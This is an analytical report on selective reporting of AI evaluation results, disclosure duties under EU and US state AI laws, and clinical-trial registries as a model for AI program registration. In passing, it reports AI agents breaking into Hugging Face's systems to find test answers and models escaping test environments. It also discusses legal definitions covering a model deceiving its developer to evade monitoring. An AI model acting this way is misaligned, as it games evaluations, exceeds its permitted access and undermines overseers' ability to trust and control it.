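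Singh and colleagues also ran real tests. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Part of the second gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

Each copy of the smaller model had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference could easily be due to chance. But a developer that picks the best of several scores benefits from chance. If it entered 27 identical copies with independent errors of that size, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality and tend to make the same mistakes, so this estimate is rough.

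Several members of the team work for Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few contests. Their commercial interest is a reason to read the claims about favoritism carefully, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of picking the best score.

#### The operator's reply

Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to real results on its site. It calculated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It attributed the difference between the identical copies to ordinary noise. It also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model.

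Arena denied favoring large companies. It said any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, including vision models. It also rejected the claim that its policy was "unstated", saying it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. An archived version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* does describe anonymous tests of unreleased models. But Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants. A small developer reading the old rules could easily have missed that option.

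Arena doesn't dispute the count of 27 in its reply. Its objection to the simulation is sound, so the 100-point figure isn't a good estimate of what Meta gained. But both sides agree that selection raises scores at first, and launch coverage uses the first score.

A separate problem with Llama 4 was that the model on the leaderboard wasn't the one most people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operator as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry to appeal to human voters. The Decoder reports that the ordinary version later performed much worse.

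#### What has changed since

By September 2025, LMArena (2025) had adopted a policy that explicitly allows multiple variants. Under this policy, it marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. The policy covers more cases than Arena's original promise, which applied only when there were more than ten variants, but it no longer specifies 2,000 new votes. LMArena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

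Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) added rules that address the Llama 4 mix-up. They apply to models that receive a score shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also release the model within two weeks and give Arena access for at least 30 days.

Singh and colleagues mainly asked for a ban on hiding scores, and Arena hasn't adopted one. Under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, Arena still shares results for unreleased models privately, and the developer can withdraw a model before the test is complete. Only tests of public models must run to the end. New votes correct for luck in a published score, but readers still can't see how many variants the developer tried.

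Arena also has more reason to keep developers happy than it did in early 2025. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It now earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies and names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organizations it works with. Paying customers would dislike a rule that exposed their weaker variants, though these business ties don't show that Arena favors them.

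#### What this means for restricted models

The study shows selective reporting of evaluation results for public models, not of misuse or customer outcomes in restricted programs. Selective reporting of evaluation results is probably worse for restricted models, though, because Arena lists only generally available models. If a developer reports the best of several private runs of a restricted model, the score will never be tested against thousands of new votes, which could bring it back down.

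Readers usually can't find out how many versions a developer tried, but they can estimate how many it could have tried before luck became a plausible explanation for a published lead. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) presents a method for this. The estimate depends on how similar the hidden variants are, since ten near-copies are less likely to produce a high score by luck than ten unrelated models. Under the paper's illustrative assumptions, 27 related variants require the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

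Yang and Chen applied the method to a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and compared each model with the one directly below it. Of the 394 leads, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tried only one version. One of the other three would also be unconvincing if the developer had tried three or more. Small leads are therefore poor evidence even from an honest developer, and hidden tries matter mainly for the few leads that look convincing.

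Better test design can also leave developers less room to select favorable results. Many benchmarks use an AI model as the judge, so a score can depend on which judge the tester picks and how they word its instructions. Using Arena data, Messing (2026) estimates in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a design accounting for these choices would reduce the potential for gaming by roughly 43%.

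### The case for withholding

Developers have a better case for withholding results than their critics often admit. Attackers read the same published reports as defenders, and keeping a flaw secret for another month may give a hospital time to install the fix. Partners also reveal their own weaknesses when they report results to the developer. If they expect those results to become public, they may stop reporting them, and the developer will then know less about how its model behaves.

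Early figures can also be wrong, as happened with the Medicare breach and Anthropic's count of reported flaws. A developer that checks its numbers before publishing may mislead fewer people than one that publishes immediately.

The most serious argument against requiring developers to publish every problem they find is that it gives them a reason to search less. A developer that reviews billions of runs will look careless next to one that never reviews its old logs and so has nothing to report. The public could be safer with a developer that monitors its models thoroughly and publishes little than with one that publishes everything it knows but has hardly looked for problems.

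These arguments justify very different amounts of secrecy. Some harms from publishing are temporary, and a developer can name or estimate when they will end. For example, disclosing a flaw becomes less dangerous once users have installed the fix, and an investigation eventually finishes. Such harms justify delaying the details, but not withholding totals.

Other harms last, but only part of the information causes them. A method for evading a filter may work on the next model too, and a training technique may stay valuable for years. A partner's name can be sensitive long after the partner has repaired its software. A developer has reason to redact these details, perhaps permanently, but can still publish how often the filter failed or how many flaws its partners fixed in total.

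A developer needs a stronger reason to say nothing at all, namely that even admitting something happened would do harm. That can be true while an intruder is still inside a system and doesn't know they've been noticed, or when a program has so few members that any figure would identify one of them. The first situation ends when the developer removes the intruder. The second is unlikely to apply to OpenAI's program, which has thousands of members.

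Liability and embarrassment explain why developers withhold some outcomes, but they don't justify it, because the people a developer harmed have the best claim to know. The risk of looking worse than competitors deserves more sympathy, since readers do misjudge companies that find more incidents because they monitor well. But a developer can reduce that risk by describing how it searched. OpenAI reviewed its old logs and published incidents from them, which shows that a company can both search and disclose. If fear of bad publicity did lead developers to search less, that would be a reason to require monitoring as well as disclosure.

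By these tests, withholding admissions figures is the hardest choice to defend. A quarterly count of applications and rejections contains no attack details and doesn't identify a partner. It might show rivals how much demand there is, but publishing it a few months late would make it less useful to them. The case for publishing vetting error rates is less clear. An impostor who learned that 3% of false identities pass still wouldn't know how to pass, but a rate of 30% would encourage more attempts. A developer that discovered such a rate could reasonably fix the check before publishing the figure.

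## What must developers report by law, and does restricted access count?

AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois require developers to report on a model's risks and on serious incidents. None of them requires a developer to publish how many applicants a restricted-access program rejected, what its customers did with the model or how many accounts it suspended. But a developer will usually have to report on the model even if access is restricted, because the laws don't exempt a release for being small or free.

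### Two laws in force, two about to start and one bill

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to test such models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

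The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies most of the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York amended its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three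 laws a de facto national standard because developers will run their most advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere.

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is only a bill. Six House members from both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it in committee on September 9. On November 25, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

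The table lists the main reporting duties. The EU deadlines come from the Code.

| Duty | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: model report** | Placing a model on the EU market | Risk assessments, results, safeguards | By release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | The Commission's AI Office | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
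| **EU: serious incident** | Serious harm or a serious cyber breach involving the model | What happened, the model's role, the response | 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (cyber breach), 10 (death) or 15 (other serious harm) | AI Office; sometimes national authorities | No publication required |
| **Three states: model report** | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Uses and restrictions; for large developers, also risk assessments and results | Before or at deployment | The public | The report, with redactions |
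| **California: incident** | A "critical safety incident" | Date, short description, why it qualifies | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized summary, yearly from 2027 |
| **New York: incident** | Same | Same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymized summary, yearly from 2028 |
| **Illinois: incident** | Same | Same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred | Emergency management agency; attorney general | Anonymized summary, yearly from 2029 |
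| **Three states: internal use** | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of the assessment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same agencies | No publication required |
| **Illinois: audit** | Being a large developer, from 2028 | Compliance, deviations, internal controls | Yearly; publication within 30 days of receiving the audit | The public; the same agencies | A summary and the redacted audit |
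| **FRONTIER Act (bill): model report** | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Similar to the states' | Before or at deployment | The public, or only the Commerce Department for some confidential releases | The report, sometimes much later |
| **FRONTIER Act (bill): incident** | A wider range of incidents | Similar to the states' | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | Anonymized summary to Congress, yearly from 2028 |

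In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Lawyers may disagree about when Illinois starts requiring model reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives January 2028. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets that date for audits and for each developer's published risk framework, and gives no separate date for model reports. Read literally, the Act requires model reports as soon as it takes effect in 2027. California requires large developers to publish similar reports anyway, so the dispute may have little practical effect.

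The state reports cover "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card can serve as the report. The report is due before or at deployment, so it can't contain outcome data, and no state law requires the developer to add any later. The next report is due only when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.

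Penalties also differ. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### "Placing on the market" and "deploy"

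Under the EU Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for it. The Act sets no minimum number of users. Its introductory notes list access through an API (a connection that lets other software send the model requests) as one way to place a model on the market, so a developer can do so without handing over a copy.

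The state laws instead use "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving one outside user access is enough to meet this definition, which doesn't mention commercial activity or a public launch.

In California and New York, giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" doesn't count as deploying it, so giving METR or Apollo Research access for an evaluation shouldn't trigger a model report. Without this exemption, a developer would have to publish its risk report before an outside evaluator could help it assess the risk. Illinois also exempts access for "researching", but the research must be about the model, so access for a university that uses a model to study proteins probably isn't exempt.

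The EU Act has no identical exemption. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act has separate rules for those tests and requires some of them to be registered.

### A model for 50 vetted companies

Suppose a large developer gives 50 vetted companies free access to a new model for security work and plans no public release. The model is above both computing thresholds, and the companies are in the three states and in Germany. They use the model through the developer's servers to find flaws in their own software, then fix those flaws.

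| Law | Is a model report due? | Best argument that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably | A free pilot isn't a commercial activity, or is testing before market release |
| California SB 53 | Probably | The companies have access mainly to evaluate the model |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably | Same |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 or 2028 | Probably | Same, or mainly to research the model |
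| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Yes, but the public may have to wait | Same as in California |

The argument that free restricted access is not commercial activity is weak. A company that gives its product to potential customers, or to firms whose success it can advertise, is doing business even if it charges nothing. The argument would be stronger for a developer that gave a model to a university without expecting any commercial benefit.

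The evaluation argument depends on facts that outsiders may not know. The state laws don't specify whose purpose counts, and the developer may mainly want to learn how its model performs while each company wants to repair its software. A court could look at what the contract requires. Evaluation would be a plausible main purpose if the companies had to run set tests, report every error and keep the model away from live products, but if they could use the model as they liked and feedback was optional, the main purpose would be use. Project Glasswing resembles the second arrangement, since Anthropic created it so that partners could find and repair flaws.

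The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers some support for this reading. It defines "deploy" in nearly the same words as the state laws, then adds a special rule for deployments under confidentiality obligations. That rule would be unnecessary if confidential releases to selected users weren't deployments. The bill shows how some legislators understand this wording, but an unpassed federal bill can't settle what a California statute means.

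#### Where a small change in the program could change the answer

Under the EU Act, the location of the companies with access matters most. If none of the 50 companies had access in the EU, the developer wouldn't have placed the model on the EU market. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 only to organizations in the United States. A developer can therefore keep a model outside the EU's reporting rules by giving access only to partners outside the EU.

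California's SB 53 has a wider territorial reach than New York's RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that RAISE applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, a limit that SB 53 doesn't have.

The developer could also offer a product built on the model instead of the model itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Security, its code-scanning service. Under the EU Act's introductory notes, a developer's model counts as placed on the market when the developer sells a system built on it. The state laws have no such passage, so a lawyer could argue that customers use the scanner and not the model. The counterargument is that customers are using the model in any ordinary sense, because they submit code to it and receive its findings.

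Many programs offer a less restricted version of a model that is already public. The state laws require another report only if the new version is "substantially modified", and they leave large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide this. Switching off some filters for approved users may not qualify, even though it can greatly change what those users can do.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber before publishing the model's system card. If the model was new or substantially modified, California law required a report by the time the first customers had access, unless their access was mainly for evaluation. If it was neither, the existing GPT-5.6 card may have been enough. In either case, a late system card doesn't prove a violation, because a shorter document can contain everything the law requires.

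### Most of 2026's known incidents fall outside the state definitions

The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident, and it covers four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
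- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The last item doesn't apply if the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

An earlier version of SB 53 defined reportable incidents more broadly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". As a result, the theft of even the most dangerous restricted model's weights would not be reportable until someone got hurt.

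Goyal and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face didn't trigger mandatory reporting, citing California's narrow definition. They are probably right, but the exception for evaluations may not be the reason, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. Reporting would then depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were attacking someone else's computers to find test answers, which isn't the same as deceiving their developer.

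The Medicare breach would also be hard to fit into the definition, since it caused no known injury. OpenAI took longer to notify the Australian agency than any of the state deadlines allowed, but those deadlines didn't cover this kind of incident or require notice to its victim.

The definition also leaves out the most likely incidents in a customer program. It doesn't cover an outsider who borrows an approved user's login, because that person hasn't touched the model's weights. If a customer uses the model to attack a rival, the developer need not report the attack unless the harm reaches catastrophic levels. Even then, an attack that the customer closely directed might not count, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. These laws don't require customers to report incidents, though members of the public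 may do so.

The EU Code covers more because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches and cyberattacks. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market when it helped break into Hugging Face, OpenAI may have had to notify the AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. The Code doesn't require OpenAI or the AI Office to publish that notice.

The FRONTIER Act would widen the American definition to include any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was injured. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The definition would still usually exclude a customer's deliberate misuse of a model that stayed under control.

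### Models that only the developer uses

In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the report, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some insiders thought the models' safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

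Under the state laws, a developer that never gives a model to a third party hasn't deployed it, so it doesn't have to publish a risk report, the main public report those laws require, however capable the model is. The same is true if only outside evaluators get access. OpenAI could publish 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model in October without any state law requiring it to publish a report on the model with them.

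The state laws partly fill this gap by requiring large developers to send officials summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around the developer's oversight. A developer's published framework must also explain how the developer assesses and manages these risks, and the developer must follow it. Without the framework requirement, a developer could avoid sending summaries by making no assessments.

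By default, developers must report every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state to agree to the new schedule. GPT-5.6-Cyber and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out less than three months apart, so officials could learn about a risk posed by one model after its developer had started using the next.

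The risk summaries still matter, because they may be the only information the law requires about the strongest models. But they don't have to list how many times a model broke out of a test environment or which outside systems it reached.

The EU rules are less clear on internal use. The Act's introductory notes exempt a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the same passage says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so a regulator could dispute a developer's claim that such a model is exempt. The exemption would also be harder to claim for an unreleased model that writes much of the code for the developer's public products.

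### What officials receive and the public doesn't

The three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records law, which normally lets anyone request government documents. A journalist who knew that OpenAI had filed an incident report in California still could not obtain it this way.

New York's exemption may contain a drafting mistake. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the law, but the duty to send them is in section 1422, so a requester could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. A court would probably reject that argument, because the law also provides for developers to submit these reports confidentially.

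The planned annual reports will give the public little more than totals. California's first report is due from January 1, 2027, and will contain anonymized, combined information about incidents the state has reviewed. If the narrow definition excludes most events, the total could be zero even after a year of widely reported breaches, and readers could easily mistake that for evidence that nothing went wrong.

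Anonymity also works poorly when few companies are large enough to be covered. Anyone who follows the news could probably guess which company a detailed description was about, so officials may remove the details that would make it useful. California's report covers only incidents, but New York and Illinois can add other information their agencies consider relevant to model safety. Those two states could therefore publish general findings about internal use.

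Developers can redact documents they must publish themselves to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. That is better than the terms of METR and Redwood's study of OpenAI's monitoring, which didn't let the evaluators independently disclose the redactions.

#### Illinois's audits

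From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent auditor check every year whether they have complied with the rules on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries. This could be the first regular outside check on what counts as deployment. An auditor could ask for a list of everyone who had access to a model and decide whether the developer was right to treat them as evaluators. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

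The auditor will see unredacted documents, but the state gets only the redacted report, even on request. Officials will therefore have to trust the developer's redactions almost as much as the public does. The audit section doesn't directly cover the separate incident-reporting rules, though an auditor would still check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

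New York and Illinois also require large developers to file disclosure statements, which list owners, addresses and contacts but not the developers' models or restricted-access programs.

### The White House Accord and the federal bill

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Under Illinois law, a large developer that failed to hire an auditor could be fined up to $1 million from 2028, or $3 million if it had violated the law before.

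The accord could have one indirect legal effect, because all three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knowingly and falsely claimed in public to have the accord's controls could violate state law, even though it couldn't violate the accord.

Federal officials and legislators have also tried to limit the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would ban certain state AI rules for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American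 AI Act* (2026) that the draft's wording could override all three frontier laws.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets, so the word "new" may not protect existing laws. Until Congress passes such a law, developers must comply with the state laws as they take effect.

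The federal bill would probably improve incident reporting. It defines incidents more broadly, sets a 72-hour deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organization to assess their risks, including those from internal use, at least every six months.

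The bill could reduce what the public learns about restricted releases. If a developer deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of "security or national security", the bill would let it delay its public report until it first deploys the model without those obligations. The developer would still have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time it deploys the model. A cybersecurity program for 50 vetted companies could fit this rule if its contracts were confidential. If the developer never released the model more widely, it would never have to publish the report that California law probably requires today.

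## Would registering programs in advance make their results more trustworthy?

Registering a program means publishing a dated record of its existence and planned measurements before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers have registered trials publicly for more than two decades. Registration has helped outsiders catch missing results and switched measures, but many trial sponsors still break the law on reporting results, and the US regulator rarely does more than send letters. An AI registry would probably have the same benefits, and the same weakness if nobody enforced its rules.

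### How a registry exposes selective reporting

A developer can mislead readers without publishing a single false figure. It can run several programs and report only the best, much as developers could with private variants on Chatbot Arena. It can also run one program, track 20 measures and report whichever improved, in which case luck alone can supply the good news. Suppose the measures are independent and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success when nothing has really changed. The chance of at least one false success is:

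1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With a public registry, outsiders can notice both tactics. If they find five entries and one report, they can ask about the other four programs. If an entry lists repair time as the main measure and the report leads with the number of flaws found, they can ask why. The developer doesn't have to answer, but outsiders now know it should have data, and in Dye's model that makes them view its silence less favorably.

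The entry has to be early and specific. A developer that registers after seeing the first month's data can pick a measure that already looks good. A developer that registers early but promises only to measure "security benefits" can still choose the measure later.

### What companies left out about antidepressants

Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance about trials they want to use to get a drug approved. The agency therefore knows about failures that never reach a journal. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews to check what companies had published about 12 antidepressants. They compared 74 trials, with over 12,000 patients, with the matching journal articles. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, gives the counts:

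| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | — | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

According to the journals, 94% of the trials had positive results, compared with 51% according to the FDA. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

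The number of unpublished trials depends on what counts as published. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own. Of those, 23 appeared in articles that combined several trials, and only nine were not published anywhere. Most of the combined articles didn't address the original question of whether the drug beat a placebo. An AI developer could hide a failure the same way by publishing one total for several programs.

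The companies published selectively even though the FDA had a record of every trial. That record let researchers catch them, but only years later, after many doctors had relied on the articles. A confidential AI registry that only officials could read would have the same problem.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, leading journals and US law required public registration of many trials. Companies published seven of the 15 negative trials of these drugs (47%) in line with the FDA's view, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much as they had the older drugs' effect.

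The team thinks the new rules probably played a major role, but concedes that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to much of the improvement without them. The sample is also small, and one company's habits can affect several trials.

In the team's list of trials, eight of the 15 negative trials have a public registry number. All eight reached a journal, six of them in line with the FDA's view. The other two appeared only in a combined article, which reached a favorable result using a different method of handling patients who dropped out. Of the seven negative trials without a registry number, six were never published. This is what we would expect if registration made trials harder to hide but still left room for spin. However, five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, so the pattern could also come from one company's decisions.

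### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

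Researchers publish nearly all of the institute's large trials, so missing studies can't explain much of the drop. The freedom to choose the main measure after seeing the results is a more likely explanation. Among the 25 later trials, 12 had a significant positive result on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers could have made that measure the main one, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), which is close to the earlier rate.

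Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute became more involved in running its trials. They checked whether later trials used tougher comparisons, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after).

Many of the later trials may also have registered well after they started. Of the 25, 18 received their first funding before the US public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Late registration can stop researchers from switching measures once they see the final results, but they may already have seen early results by then. An AI registry should show the date of each entry next to the date when the first customer got access.

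### The difference between registering and reporting

A 2007 US law requires sponsors, the organizations responsible for trials, to submit the results of certain trials to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the data for the main measure. The first results under the law's clarified rules were due in January 2018. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole registry in September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due.

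Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of the trials (40.9%) and had submitted results, on time or late, for 2,686 (63.8%). Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other nonindustry sponsors. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%. The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018.

These figures cover only results on the registry, and some sponsors publish elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that of 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, 46% had results on a registry, but 81% had results in some form within five years.

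All of the trials DeVito and colleagues counted were on the registry, so failure to register can't explain the missing results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers registered trials that mostly had no legal duty to report results, which helps show what that duty adds. In October 2020, about 90% of the universities' trials that had passed the one-year mark had no results on the registry, and US law required results for only four of them.

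The gap between the UK and US figures suggests that a legal duty makes reporting more likely even when the regulator barely enforces it. But part of the gap probably has other causes, since DeVito and colleagues found that trials run entirely outside the United States were less likely to have reported results, even among those the law covered.

*Result Publication of Chinese Trials in World Health Organization Primary Registries* supports the same conclusion, with a publication rate of 35% for Chinese trials, compared with 46% for trials sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health. But the 35% covers only registered trials, so it can't show how many researchers would have published without registration.

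| Arrangement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Journals refuse unregistered trials | Registrations in 2005, after leading editors announced this rule | Up 73% in five months |
| Public entry, almost no legal duty to post results | UK universities, 2020 | About 10% of due trials had results |
| Public entry, legal duty, hardly any penalties | US law, 2019 | 64% had results, 41% on time |
| Public entry, legal duty, regular fines | None | Unknown |

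The last row is empty because the FDA seems never to have fined anyone for missing results. DeVito and colleagues found no fines, although they estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* reports that the agency's tracking page showed none for the five years to April 2026. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the possible penalty at $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay.

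The newest official figure comes from the FDA (2026), which announced in April that 29.6% of studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. That is somewhat lower than the 36% in DeVito and colleagues' 2019 data, but the FDA used its own method to decide which studies to count, so the difference may not be a real improvement. Just before the announcement, the agency had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

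The FDA rarely takes stronger action. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counts 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and eight formal letters of noncompliance since 2021. The agency sent two more letters in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). When campaigners petitioned for more openness and for fines, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to penalties (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

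Outsiders do some of the checking on whether clinical trials report their results. DeVito and colleagues built a website that lists each trial with overdue results and ranks sponsors. No one could build such a list for restricted-access AI programs today, because no public record shows which programs exist and when their results are due.

### What exists for AI

The EU AI Act includes a kind of registration, but most of it isn't public. Under Article 60 of the original 2024 text, a developer that wants to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before selling them must submit a plan to a national authority, get approval and register the test. The registration names the developer, describes the system and its purpose, summarizes the plan, and later records whether the developer suspended or ended the test. A test can last six months and can be extended for another six.

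Only the European Commission and national market surveillance authorities can read these entries, unless the developer consents to making them public. Tests of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a separate secure section of the database, and tests of systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally.

Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer builds or tests a system under an authority's supervision. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons. The report could contain outcome data, but it becomes public only if both the authority and the developer agree, so a developer with disappointing results can keep it private.

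Neither article is likely to cover a program like Project Glasswing. Article 60 concerns listed uses such as hiring, education and credit, which don't include looking for flaws in one's own software. The other article concerns sandboxes, which developers can choose whether to enter.

Researchers have made broader proposals for AI experiments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require registration, and that authors who didn't register explain why. Reviewers would ask how many configurations the authors tried, a number that readers of Chatbot Arena scores usually don't have. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks whether a public, verifiable plan existed before anyone built the evaluation. The plan should state what the evaluation will measure, what claims it is meant to support and how much access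 testers will have to the model.

These proposals cover experiments and evaluations. A registry of access programs would also need to cover admissions, incidents and what customers do with the restricted model.

Someone would also have to require registration. Medical journals could do so because researchers needed to publish in them. AI developers announce results on their own websites, so conferences can't force them to register by rejecting their papers. Governments could make registration a legal duty, and large customers or outside evaluators could make it a condition of taking part. Turner and colleagues favor going further with Registered Reports, in which a journal decides, before the results exist, whether to publish a study. A developer could do something similar by agreeing, before testing starts, that an outside evaluator may publish the results.

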